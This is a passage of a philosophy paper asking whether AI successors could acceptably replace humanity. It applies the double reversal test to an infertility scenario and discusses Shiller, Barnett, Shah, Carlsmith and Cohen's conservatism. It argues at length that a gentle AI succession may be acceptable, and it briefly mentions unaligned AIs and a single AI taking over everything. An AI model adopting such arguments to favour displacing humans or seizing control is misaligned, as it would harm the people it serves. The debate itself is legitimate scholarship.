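The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose $B$ is 8, $A$ is 10, $E$ is 3 and $R$ is 5. Leaving the water alone then yields −2, which is better than the −5 from poisoning it again. But with clean water the therapy would also yield −5, so people would do better without it. They could therefore sensibly refuse to return to their original level of intelligence, even though leaving it was a mistake.

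The gap between the two conditions is $E+R$, the cost of the therapy plus the cost of undoing it. This gap is small in the water case, since Bostrom and Ord stipulate that the therapy is affordable. Adding poison would seem absurd even if the poison were free. The objection therefore gives critics of cognitive enhancement little support. It matters more when a transition greatly harms those who live through it, as replacing one civilization with another would.

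### An incurable infertility

To apply the test to succession, suppose that all humans become incurably infertile, so the last person will die within about a century. People therefore build AI heirs to carry on civilization. The heirs are conscious and mortal, like the AIs in the swapped case, and their future has the same expected value as the human future would have had without the infertility.

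A thousand years after the last human death, the cause of the infertility has disappeared. The heirs find preserved human cells from which they could raise new people. There is room for only one civilization, so the heirs would have to make way for a human future as good as their own, on the same peaceful terms as in the swapped case.

Most people would probably say that the last humans should make the heirs, and that the heirs should not have to make way a thousand years later. If the double reversal test works here as it does in the water case, AI succession would have been good even if nobody had ever become infertile.

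In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) defend something close to the first step. They consider threats such as irreversible climate change and incurable viruses, which must develop slowly enough to leave time to prepare. They take the idea for their heirs from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to replace her seriously ill daughter with a robot. Each robot would learn one person's voice, knowledge, tastes and affections. Some robots would gradually replace the people they had copied, and others would help the last survivors find a copy before they died. Lavazza and Vilaça argue that humans collectively have intrinsic value, and that if extinction would destroy it, we should try to save at least part of it.

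They are more hesitant about replacing a humanity that is in no danger. They write that if we could make conscious machines, we could think of replacing people to achieve a more just and less violent society. But they ask who could decide on such a project without universal agreement, and they call a humanity clearly at risk of extinction "a different case".

Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, calls their proposal an "insurance policy" and worries that it accepts extinction too quickly, since the effort of preparing successors might better go toward keeping humans alive. Erler also acknowledges the reply that it would be irresponsible to have no plan in case we fail. In the infertility case, the worry does not arise because no cure is possible. If a cure were possible, people who built heirs instead of looking for one would be choosing against future humans, and many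 of us would no longer approve of the first step.

His other doubt is about consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça think their robots would probably not be conscious as we are, and concede that such robots would preserve only part of what is valuable about the world. Erler doubts they would preserve much. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life spent like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we became extraordinarily good at chess or the piano. He thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

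Consciousness makes the first step more attractive, but it also changes the second. Lavazza and Vilaça see it as a point in favour of unconscious heirs that such heirs might one day restart life and bring back beings like us, so that the Earth could fully recover its lost value. If the heirs feel nothing, bringing humans back probably deprives nobody of anything. Most people would welcome it, and the double reversal test would go no further, because it works only if we refuse this step. If the heirs are conscious, we refuse because displacing them would cause them a loss that has no counterpart in the water case.

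### Who would have to make way

The infertility case involves two decisions, and the test uses our judgments about them to reach a conclusion about a third. The table compares all three.

| Decision | What happens otherwise | Who makes way |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI heirs for an infertile humanity | Nobody follows the last humans | Nobody |
| Bring humans back a thousand years later | The heirs' civilization continues | The heirs |
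| Replace a fertile humanity with AIs | Human civilization continues | Humans |

Making the AI heirs displaces nobody, because infertility ends humanity either way. Approving of it therefore commits a judge to very little. Even someone who would choose an AI future over a human one only if it were a hundred times better could approve, since the alternative here is an empty planet.

The second decision would displace the heirs. Even if they all lived out their lives in peace, they would raise no children. They would see their schools close and their projects pass to strangers, and some of them would be the last of their kind. The civilization that replaced theirs would be no better. The humans who might take their place do not exist yet, so not creating them would harm none of them. The heirs therefore have a claim against being displaced because they exist and the change would disrupt their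 lives, whether or not they are AIs.

A fertile humanity has the same claim to protection as the heirs. We already exist, we would see our schools close, and the AIs who might replace us are only a proposal. Anyone who would protect the heirs for this reason should also protect us. Our answers about the infertility case therefore don't support unforced succession, and the reason behind the second answer counts against it.

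The judges from the swapped case show the same thing. Ada and Cleo would let humans return if the two civilizations were equally good, so the test yields no conclusion about them. Ben and Dan would create the AI heirs and refuse to displace them, as the test requires, yet both would consistently refuse to let an equally good AI civilization replace a humanity that was not dying. When the civilizations are equally good, only someone who prefers AIs could refuse to bring humans back and also accept that replacement.

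A strict consequentialist might reply that claims matter only through their effect on total value, which is equal by stipulation. But then she should be indifferent between bringing humans back and not, and the test works only if she refuses. If she counts the heirs' losses as an extra harm of displacing them, she must count ours as an extra harm of displacing us. These losses are the $R$ and the $E$ of Weidemann's problem. Both were small enough to ignore in the water case, but here each is the harm of ending a civilization.

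Person-affecting reasons also differ between the scenarios. Bostrom and Ord's therapy is somatic, so it changes the bodies of those who receive it and not what their children inherit. The same people drink the poison, take the therapy and recover, so the test can take their interests into account. They would also have gained from the therapy if the water had been clean.

In the infertility case, the two decisions affect different groups. Making the heirs may help the last humans, who will have no younger generation to look after them in old age or finish what they started. Refusing to bring humans back protects AIs who live a thousand years later. Replacing a fertile humanity would impose losses on people alive now for the sake of AIs who might never exist, and on a person-affecting view, the good lives of those AIs are no reason to create them. If a judge approves of making the heirs and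 rejects bringing humans back, we learn nothing about how she would weigh the interests of those affected by replacing a fertile humanity.

The distinction between acting and allowing, which Bostrom and Ord set aside, is also more important here, because nobody chooses the infertility, but without it humanity would end only if someone decided that it should.

It is also uncertain whether we should refuse to displace the heirs. The last humans might have made them on the understanding that they would bring humanity back as soon as they could. The first heirs would then resemble trustees, looking after the planet until its owners returned. Heirs born centuries later never agreed to this and might deny that it bound them. But a judge who thinks it does bind them will let humans return, and again the test's conclusion will not follow.

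### How humanity ends and what is lost

These claims against displacement are easy to confuse with a judgment that one future is better than the other. A distinction in Torres's (2025) *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* helps to separate them. Going Extinct is the process by which humanity ends, including any suffering and early death. Being Extinct is the condition that follows, in which there are no more humans.

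Torres uses the distinction to sort opinions about whether extinction would be bad. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early death involved in Going Extinct. Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct can also be bad, because of everything that would never happen. If everyone freely decided to have no children, an equivalence theorist would find nothing bad about humanity's disappearance, but the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, though most would object to a violent end.

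The infertile humanity that leaves heirs and the fertile humanity that AIs replace both end in a world with an AI civilization and no humans, but they get there differently. Existing people's claim against being displaced is about Going Extinct, the process that leads to that world. A person can believe that the AI future would be just as good as the human one and still object to making people give way to it, so her objection is not evidence that she rates the AI future lower. Similarly, her refusal to displace the heirs would not show that she rates their future above the human future that could replace it.

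We approve of the heirs mostly because they prevent at least part of the further loss that would follow humanity's end. If that loss is happiness that nobody will ever feel, heirs whose future has the same expected value make up for all of it. If it is unfinished work, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, the heirs might finish it. People who think there is reason to preserve humanity as such will say that something is still missing.

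Some philosophers define humanity so broadly that the heirs might belong to it. Torres quotes Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", and a similar one from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who include any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. By these definitions, humanity might survive both the infertility and an unforced succession, but that would not settle whether the succession was acceptable. Torres points out that if a superintelligence that counted as human killed everyone alive, we might still want to call it a horrible catastrophe. Nobody is killed in a peaceful succession, but the people being replaced lose just as much whether or not we call their successors human.

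### Replacement that displaces nobody

The test works better if we change the story so that nobody has to make way. Suppose the infertility only halves the number of births for a century, and AIs take over the work the missing people would have done. When births recover, nobody proposes to sterilize people or switch off AIs to restore the old balance between them. If there is room for everybody, this is good evidence that adding the AIs would have been worthwhile even without the infertility. But the result is a shared civilization with as many humans as before, so the argument supports adding AIs to the world but not replacing humans.

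The heirs could also be the people themselves. Erler describes a "benign" form of extinction in which humanity disappears but its members survive as a new, posthuman species. For example, people might escape a fatal disease by turning into conscious machines, then decline to turn back into flesh when the disease is gone. The same individuals are affected at every stage, as in the water case, and there is some reason to think that they would have done well to change even without the disease. This assumes that a person could survive the change, which is a contested claim about personal identity. Even if it is true, these heirs would be transformed humans, so this would not be AI succession.

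The remaining possibility is a replacement so gradual that it harms no existing person. Suppose couples freely choose to have 1.6 children on average, which makes each generation four-fifths the size of the last. Torres reports that a human population may need as few as 150 people or as many as 40,000 to have enough genetic diversity to last. A population of 8 billion would take 55 generations to fall below the higher figure, or about 1,650 years at 30 years a generation. AIs would slowly fill the places left empty. Everyone who wanted children would have them, and nobody would lose a home or a life's work. We also have to assume that the last few generations would not be lonely or in despair. That is a demanding condition, since Torres thinks that knowing humanity is about to end could cause a kind of suffering that other catastrophes do not.

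If all this holds, no existing person has a claim against being displaced. Torres, who accepts an equivalence view with some qualifications, should find little or nothing bad in how this humanity ends. According to Torres, the philosopher Jan Narveson thinks we have no obligation to keep humanity going if people freely choose not to have children. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that current people could not reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if permitting it had no involuntary bad effects on their interests. Even a utilitarian like Sidgwick might no longer call this extinction a crime, because the heirs' happiness would replace the happiness humans would have had.

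For the second half of the test, suppose the AI heirs could bring humans back just as gently, by choosing to make fewer heirs over many generations. If a judge thinks this would be bad, she cannot object that it would displace anyone. She must also believe that a world without humans does not need correcting when its AI civilization is equally good. If she still thinks it would be bad for AIs to gradually replace a fertile humanity, Bostrom and Ord's burden of proof applies to her after all, and she must give a reason other than harm to existing people.

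She may be able to meet it, for instance by saying that people who love humanity have a reason to keep it, which later heirs would not share. She may also decline both changes because neither would make anything better. In the water case, people become cleverer by leaving the water alone, but at parity, exchanging humans for AIs or AIs for humans adds no value. A judge with no special attachment to either civilization can therefore call a gentle succession pointless, but she has no basis for calling it bad. Even if the argument persuades her that such a succession would be acceptable, it gives her no reason to bring one about.

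## Artificial descendants compared with human children

A gentle succession, in which one population dwindles and another takes its place, resembles the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. In a little over a century, nearly everyone alive today will be dead, and people who do not exist yet will run everything, with values we did not choose. Someone from the year 1500 would probably find much of modern life baffling or wicked, and we might feel the same about the people of 2500. Yet hardly anyone thinks we should stop having children unless the next generation will be clearly better than ours, so it is unclear why artificial descendants should have to be better than we are.

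### Shiller's case for better descendants

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should prefer artificial descendants if their lives would be much better than ours. He assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, so that they could fall in love, write novels or enjoy the beauty of a theorem. He admits that the possibility of artificial consciousness is controversial and does not try to defend it properly. He also assumes that we could fairly easily avoid giving these minds our worst traits. Evolution shaped our ancestors to survive, whether or not they enjoyed their lives. As a result, we grow old and ill, want things we cannot have, and are often cruel. Shiller sees no reason why an intelligent being must have these faults.

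Shiller also needs a principle about future generations that applies even when our choices affect who will exist. If we burn less fuel, people will meet and have children at different times, and before long the population will consist of different individuals. If we burn the fuel and leave a hotter planet, the people living on it cannot complain that we made them worse off, so long as their lives are worth living, because they would never have existed if we had burned less. Most of us still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for our own gain. Shiller turns this conviction into the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, under which we should not improve our own well-being if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more, even if our choice affects who will exist. Under his Future Beneficence Principle, we ought to make later generations much better off if we can do so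 without giving up much ourselves, again even if this changes who they will be.

Many people will find it easier to accept the ban on harming than the duty to benefit. Shiller argues that we should accept both principles or reject both, because he can find no good way of separating them. He distrusts the distinction between harming, as something we do, and failing to benefit, as something we merely allow. He thinks its appeal comes from the difference between intending a bad result and foreseeing it, which is not part of either principle. The principles also can't be separated by saying that we must not lower anybody's well-being but need not raise it, because when our choices decide who exists, we cannot lower the well-being of any particular future person. We can only choose between one group of people who live less well and another group who live better, so a rule against choosing the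 first group requires us to choose the second.

In a footnote, Shiller considers the reply that history may have a present course, which we must not steer toward less well-being but need not steer toward more. This reply resembles a defence of the status quo. Shiller connects it with the philosopher Carolina Sartorio's notion of "moral inertia", and answers that the idea makes sense when we can tell where history is going independently of our own actions, but not when everything depends on exactly what we do. His answer seems right about how happy people will be in 2500, but less so about whether there will be any people. If nobody decides to replace humanity, humans will probably keep having children, and we can identify that course without knowing how well they will live. A judge who relied on moral inertia would therefore favour humans in the original case and AIs in the swapped case,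 and would have to explain why the present course deserves such respect.

Shiller also argues that nearly every important policy will do both good and harm in the far future. If only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything, so the good must have some moral weight. This does not show that it has equal weight. Suppose a judge counts every loss double. Ending a civilization worth 150 then counts as a loss of 300, so she will require a replacement worth 300, whether the incumbents are humans or AIs. Shiller can reply that no one suffers the loss of those future lives, because the children the incumbents would have had never come to exist. If the judge instead compares overall levels of well-being, replacing a civilization worth 150 with another worth 150 leaves no loss to double.

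Shiller applies the Future Beneficence Principle to artificial creatures. He argues that human lives are much worse than lives could be, that we could design artificial creatures whose lives would come closer to the best possible, and that our limited land, energy and materials would produce more well-being if we used them for those creatures. He concludes that once we can create lives that are significantly better than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them. He compares this with Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should select, from the children they could have, one whose life they expect to be at least as good as any other's. Shiller's principle also covers all later generations, which would share the benefits if the new civilization lasted.

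Under Shiller's proposal, humanity could go extinct without anyone having to die early or act against their will. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial children for company. Shiller would not stop anyone from having biological children, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse to be replaced. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do.

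Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes life deeper, since an achievement means little without obstacles. He replies that we could give artificial creatures whichever obstacles are good for them. It would be remarkable luck if humans already had just the right amount of misery, or if our lifespan were ideal for an intelligent being. Bostrom and Ord's test rests on the same reasoning about local optima, which works here because Shiller is comparing better lives with worse ones.

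One objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller answers that it will probably be easier to design a good life from scratch than to repair bodies that were never made for easy repair. Even perfected humans would need food and space that artificial creatures might do without. The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller thinks that artificial creatures could differ from one another much more than people do. If the human species has value in itself, we could keep a few small communities of people, so that humans would survive but no longer direct civilization.

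Shiller's argument for replacing humans requires AI lives to be *significantly* better than ours. If they were only as good and used the same resources, the Future Beneficence Principle would give us no reason to replace humans, and the Future Nonmaleficence Principle would not forbid it. The same would hold for replacing AIs with humans if the AIs existed first. Shiller's condition marks the point at which he would recommend a replacement, not the point at which he would accept one, so it should not be read as a bar above 1. His two principles do not mention species, so they would equally support replacing AIs that have poor lives with humans who have much better ones.

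Shiller grants that we have an "understandable attachment" to our species but doubts that anything weighty justifies it. He says sceptics might look for something irreplaceable in us, and he dismisses the obvious candidate, that we are products of nature, as ad hoc. He has less to say about what the successors would do with the world. They might be healthy and happy but devote themselves to projects we would consider pointless or wrong.

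### AIs with other preferences

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that a future with unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that do not share human preferences, might not be so bad. He considers three moral views. Total utilitarians want the universe to contain as much well-being as possible. Others want the human species to continue for its own sake, a view Barnett rejects partly because he considers it speciesist. Still others care mainly about people who are alive now or will be soon. The second and third groups have clear reasons to want AIs to share our preferences, but Barnett thinks total utilitarians do not.

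Barnett concludes that making AIs share our preferences has very uncertain value for a utilitarian, and is plausibly about neutral. One of his reasons is that unaligned AIs may well be conscious. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a very primitive flatworm, so consciousness has arguably evolved more than once. His other reason is that human preferences are not very utilitarian. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. Humans most often bring conscious creatures into existence to use them for something, such as meat. People also like to leave wild land alone, although it could hold computers running enormous numbers of happy minds. AIs that learned from human writing would share many of our moral concepts and might lack some of these inhibitions.

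This dispute is about the expected value of an AI future, not about how high the bar should be. But an argument in the comments under his post could seem to justify a higher bar, because it is about what anyone with values stands to lose when others take over.

### One value system in a million

In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, found it "pretty wild" to expect utilitarian values to do better under unaligned AIs than under humans. We know that some humans are utilitarians, but we don't know what those AIs would value.

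He illustrated the point with a toy model. Imagine that a million different value systems are compatible with humanity's general moral concepts, and that one of them is yours. Humans hold a thousand of them, including yours, and give each the same weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. AIs hold some other number, $S$, drawn at random from the same million. The chance that their selection includes your values is $S/1{,}000{,}000$, and if it does, your values get a weight of $1/S$. The expected weight is therefore

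$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{1}{S}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The number $S$ cancels out, so your value system's expected influence is only a thousandth of its influence among humans, however many value systems the AIs adopt.

That apparently overwhelming reason to keep humans in charge depends on the assumption that you care about nothing that other value systems would produce. Suppose instead that a rival system achieves a fraction $f$ of what yours would achieve with the same resources. A future in which your values have weight $w$ is then worth $w+(1-w)f$ to you, where 1 is the worth of a future run entirely on your values. The table compares the two futures for several values of $f$.

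| $f$ | Human future | AI future | Human future divided by AI future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01099 | 0.010001 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.5000005 | 1.001 |

If other people's values produce even a hundredth of what yours would, the advantage of human control falls from a factor of 1,000 to about 10%, and if they produce half, it falls to 0.1%. The model's large result therefore depends on your values being so different from everyone else's that you would consider nearly all of the human future a waste too.

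Shah later explained that he had meant the model only to show why someone with values would rather keep them in place than draw new ones, other things being equal. How much that person should worry depends on how closely the new values would resemble their own, and Shah thought that broadly utilitarian values were not fragile.

### Children draw new values too

Barnett asked whether Shah would say the same about human generational replacement, since we do not know the values of the next generation of humans either. If Shah was not worried about them because they would be human, he seemed to be assuming that moral values are innate rather than cultural, which Barnett thought a bold claim. If he was relying on our long experience of human generations, Barnett pointed out that utilitarianism had hardly existed as a culture 500 or 1,000 years ago, and a value that recent might disappear again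 even without AIs.

We can add generations to the toy model. Suppose that each generation gives your values nine-tenths of the weight that its parents gave them, and draws the remaining tenth of its values afresh from the million. After $t$ generations the weight of your values is

$$w_t=\frac{0.9^t}{1{,}000}+\frac{1-0.9^t}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

After ten generations of human descendants, or about 300 years, your values still have about 350 times their expected weight under AIs. After 66 generations, or about 2,000 years, the ratio falls to two. If human values drift at that rate and the future is long, the advantage your values have today with children as successors will eventually disappear.

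Shah agreed that a generation devoted to war and slavery would be bad. He still expected to share more values with future humans than with unaligned AIs, because he has much more background in common with future humans. He added that this does not require values to be innate, since some values might suit many human cultures but not AI cultures. He also thought that people might soon choose their values much more deliberately, which would reduce drift in values.

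In the model's terms, his answer is that humans draw from only some of the million value systems. Suppose that human bodies and upbringings lead people to only 10,000 of them, including yours. Even if every generation forgot everything its parents believed, the expected weight of your values would be 1/10,000, still a hundred times their expected weight among AIs that draw from the whole million. Barnett's historical example fits this reply fairly well. If utilitarianism hardly existed a thousand years ago, the first utilitarians arrived at it without inheriting it, so people can come to hold a moral view that nobody passed down to them.

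It is hard to know whether AIs would arrive at the same views. Shah thought that some humans are utilitarians partly because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and he was less sure that AIs would feel anything similar. In the usual training method, the reward changes the system from outside and is not an input to its thinking, so it is unclear what would correspond to pain. Barnett answered that AIs would probably be conscious for much the same reasons animals are, and that people would keep training them to behave in human-compatible ways even if all alignment researchers resigned.

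Barnett also argued that a change could transform the values people now hold without being bad by impartial utilitarian standards. For example, we could genetically engineer people or copy human minds onto computers, or a conscious alien species of human-level intelligence could immigrate through a portal. Shah was broadly content with the engineered people and the copied minds because he expected their values to stay close to his. The aliens worried him more than human-level unaligned AIs would, because we would have less control over the aliens. They worried him less than unaligned AIs in general, because they would not be superintelligent. He said he had barely thought about these cases, but his ranking depends on how similar the newcomers' values are and how much power they have, not on whether they are made of silicon or arrived after us.

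Shah invoked "the reversal test" by name, but he applied it to Barnett's premises rather than to succession itself. Barnett had said that AIs might lack humans' anti-utilitarian intuitions, and Shah replied that they might equally lack humans' utilitarian intuitions. Barnett had also suggested that AIs might care more than humans about reproduction, and Shah answered that they might care less, since a large majority of humans have at least one child. Such reversals are a good way to expose a one-sided guess about AIs, but they do not address whether humans or AIs should make way for the other. Barnett objected that the two possibilities were not really symmetric and that Shah had left out the best arguments for the asymmetry, but he did not give those arguments. Shah withdrew soon after because he felt that they were failing to communicate.

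### The same draw in an AI civilization

The toy model doesn't depend on biology, so we can also apply it with humans and AIs swapped. Suppose an AI belongs to a long-established civilization that holds a thousand of the million value systems, including the AI's own. Somebody proposes to hand everything over to humans, whose values would be a new random draw from the million. The AI's values have a weight of 1/1,000 if the AIs stay in control and an expected weight of 1/1,000,000 if the humans take over. The AI therefore has exactly the same reason to refuse humans that Shah has to refuse unaligned AIs.

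This looks at first like a preference for the status quo, since each judge wants to keep the civilization that already exists. To test whether it is, we have to keep the judge the same and change what she knows.

| Judge | Proposal | Weight of judge's values if the incumbents stay | Expected weight if the newcomers take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | AIs replace humans | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
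| AI | Humans replace AIs | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| Human who knows neither side's values | Humans replace AIs | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| Human who knows that the AIs hold her values | Humans replace AIs | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

A human who cares only about values will support whichever side is more likely to share hers. If she knows nothing about either side's values, she has no reason to keep the AIs, even though they are the incumbents. If she also believes that humans tend to arrive at values like hers, she will welcome the human newcomers. Her two answers would then look like a preference for humans as such, although they depend only on values. If she learns that the AI civilization already holds her values, she will want to keep it and turn away her own species.

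Judges usually know more about an existing civilization than about a proposed one. For example, we know that some humans are utilitarians, but we can only guess whether any AIs would be. A judge who distrusts unknown values or doubts forecasts about newcomers will therefore seem to have an incumbent premium, but her distrust might disappear if she could study the AIs.

The argument from values does not justify a bar above 1. A judge who rates each future by her own standards has already marked down a future in which her values have less influence, so raising the bar for the same reason would count the difference twice. To call the AI future equally good, she must think it makes up for this in some other way, perhaps because the AIs are much more numerous or use resources better. In the version of the model with $f=0$, an AI civilization would need a thousand times the resources of the human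 one to be worth as much to her. That condition is very demanding, but it is compatible with a bar of exactly 1.

### Children, corporations and paperclips

In a passage that Barnett quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects to the analogy for a different reason. He says many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs with the children we raise, and that comparing them with the corporations we create would be just as accurate. Christiano can picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing some strange equivalent of profit as easily as the optimist's vision of artificial children spreading through it and making some strange equivalent of art.

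The comparison with corporations is a useful warning against assuming that whatever we make will take after us. Corporations consist of people, yet they can pursue aims that few of those people would choose. Barnett replies that AIs with odd aims could still be conscious and enjoy achieving them. He does not think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much more worthy than an AI's desire for a paperclip. He also compares AIs to employees, who do not share all their employer's preferences but mostly fit in with the surrounding culture. But employees were already human before anyone hired them, and whether AIs count as human is in dispute.

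Most judges will think an AI future worse than the human one if AIs turn out like an automated PepsiCo, but it might be just as good if they turn out like children. Which comparison fits therefore matters a great deal for predicting the value of an AI future, but it doesn't matter once we have stipulated that the two futures are equally valuable.

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith reports that the economist Robin Hanson accuses people who fear AI of treating AIs as alien outsiders and of seeking too much control over the values that will steer the future. These people say that AIs cannot be trusted with power because their values will differ from ours. Hanson replies that the values of future humans will also differ from ours by default. Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

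He brings out the discomfort with an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believes that value is fragile. If a powerful AI had all our values except our dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with a single wonderful experience repeated forever. One argument for this fragility is that two goals can agree in familiar situations but may be unrelated far outside them. A very powerful agent searches far beyond familiar situations for whatever best satisfies its own goal, so the best possible outcome by one goal may be no better than a random one by the other.

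Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to humans as well as AIs. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetitions of the best experience, or with happy lives inside a simulation, and Yudkowsky seems to think that either would destroy nearly everything of value. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but if they could remake the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. A person who took the argument far enough would have to regard most other people as no better than machines that want to make paperclips. Carlsmith adds that she could not even trust her future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly.

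He does not accept this conclusion and thinks that a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. One way to avoid the conclusion is to claim that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls that a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

The fraction $f$ from the toy model shows why it is hard to defend accepting children but rejecting AIs because of their values. If value is fragile, $f$ is close to zero, and AI descendants with other values would be nearly worthless to us, but so would great-grandchildren who had changed their minds about a few important things. If value is robust, $f$ is high, and we have less reason to worry about either. To accept the children and reject the AIs because of their values, a person has to believe that $f$ is high for the values humans arrive at and low for those AIs arrive at.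 Shah's point about shared background makes this belief reasonable, but it is a prediction about AIs, and a judge who accepts that the AI future is equally good has agreed to set that prediction aside.

Power is another difference between AIs and children. Yudkowsky fears a single AI that takes over everything and then perfects the universe by its own standards. Children have never been in that position. They grow up slowly, share the world with their elders and with one another, and have to compromise. A small difference in values does less damage when nobody can push it to an extreme. In the cases considered here, though, the AIs grow old and die about as fast as people do, and they take over gradually. If their power is also as widely spread as ours, they are no more able than our children to remake everything to suit one set of values.

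### What parents have accepted

According to *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible*, the blogger Nostalgebraist has a historical explanation for why people treat AIs differently from human children. In the past, each generation accepted that it would die and that humanity would go on changing in ways it could neither imagine nor control. On this view, the fear of AI comes from people who hope to live indefinitely and so no longer expect to hand the future over to their descendants.

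Our ancestors had to choose between having children and having no descendants, just as an infertile humanity would have to choose between building AI heirs and having none. That they had children without demanding that they turn out better therefore tells us little about what standard successors should meet. Parents also tried to shape their children's values. They taught them manners, took them to church and worried about their friends. When a new generation rejected its parents' religion or politics, the parents often minded very much, and they put up with it partly because they could not prevent it.

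A better comparison would involve parents who could choose between descendants who kept their values and descendants with different values whose future was equally good by the parents' own standards. If they preferred the first, they would be asking more of human descendants than an equally good future, and it would no longer seem strange to ask the same of AIs. If they had no preference, they would need a reason other than different values to object to AI descendants.

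*Why I am not a successionist*, a forum post opposing succession out of a preference for the writer's own kind, comes close to describing such a choice. The writer imagines editing their own genes one at a time until the result is a very distant descendant. They are uncertain but lean toward supporting this, provided they could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it. Human descendants never meet a condition this strict. The people of 1500 did not review the changes that led to us, and they would probably have vetoed some of them.

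The writer doubts that anyone could carry out such a process and does not think it resembles how people build AI systems. The writer also argues that biology and evolution already give us a reliable way of improving and reflecting, so the risk of getting a faster method wrong is too high unless the existing one is doomed. But if someone suggested that the members of an old AI civilization try having children instead, they could make the same argument for their own way of making descendants, which would have worked for thousands of years.

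## Preferring what already exists and preferring one's own

Few parents would exchange their daughter for a happier girl, and they could give two reasons. She already exists, and she is theirs. Both reasons apply to most of the things we want to keep, so we seldom have to ask which one matters to us. In the swapped case, where AIs run an established civilization and somebody proposes to replace them with humans, the first reason favors keeping the AI civilization and the second favors the human one, which does not exist yet.

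### A better college in place of All Souls

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended the first reason, conservatism about value, although he was politically on the left. He thought, for example, that we should not reform All Souls College in Oxford in a way that made it better at promoting research but destroyed its character as an institution (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2013, *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*). He did not oppose all change to the college, which has acquired new buildings, plumbing and electricity and is still All Souls. Pugh and colleagues contrast these changes with a glass tower in the middle of the main quad, which a conservative would regret however beautiful it was.

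Someone who cares only about the research could replace the college with another that does more of it. Cohen objected that this ignores the college itself, which we can value as a particular thing and not only for how much value it has. Pugh and colleagues give the example of Michelangelo's *David*. They imagine that its material was unique, and that Michelangelo could later have destroyed the statue and used the material for another that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David*.

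This preference has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of the same name, expresses them as a condition. If an existing thing has value $x$, and its being the particular thing it is counts for a further $\Delta(x)$, we should replace it only with something whose value $y$ satisfies

$$y > x+\Delta(x).$$

If the human future is worth $x$, an AI future has to be worth more than $x+\Delta(x)$, or $1+\Delta(x)/x$ times as much. For example, if $x$ is 150 and $\Delta(x)$ is 30, the AI future has to be worth more than 180, which is 1.2 times as much. Cohen admitted that conservatism is "an expensive taste", since conservatives give up value to keep valuable things that already exist. He allowed that a large enough improvement could justify replacing something valuable, although we should still regret the loss. He also thought that justice always outweighs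 the reason to conserve.

The condition isn't specific to humans. An AI civilization thousands of years old would have its own colleges and sculptures, and Cohen's reason would count against replacing them with ours. A judge moved only by this reason would have a bar of 1.2 in both cases, so she would have an incumbent premium of 1.2 and no human premium.

### When a bias can be rational

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, asks whether a person like this is making a mistake. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as irrational, but Nebel uses the term for any disposition, rational or not, to prefer something because it is the status quo. He argues that such a disposition is sometimes fully rational.

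He thinks the reason to preserve something is a response to its value, not to its being the status quo. The reason still depends on the status quo, because we can preserve only what exists. In one of his examples, a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without expense or disruption, changing the signs by magic and giving drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left merely because the British drive there now. In the Bible, Job loses his family, and God later gives him ten children. Job had reason to want his first family preserved, even if the second was just as good, because his children, unlike driving on the left, were valuable for their own sake.

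Nebel also rewords the reversal test so that it covers preferences as well as beliefs about which outcome is better. His version can therefore challenge someone who thinks the AI and human futures are equally good but still prefers one. A conservative can answer that making people more intelligent and making them less intelligent might each damage something valuable that exists now, such as a way of life, and that this is some reason to reject both. Nebel calls this answer a partial rescue, because the reasons for raising intelligence may be stronger.

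Conservatism also removes the coincidence that made Bostrom and Ord suspicious. They thought it unlikely that humanity happened to be at a local peak in value. Pugh and colleagues point out that, on Cohen's view, human nature has its special value simply because it is the nature that exists. If we had evolved differently, that other nature would have been the one to keep, and it would have been at a local peak too.

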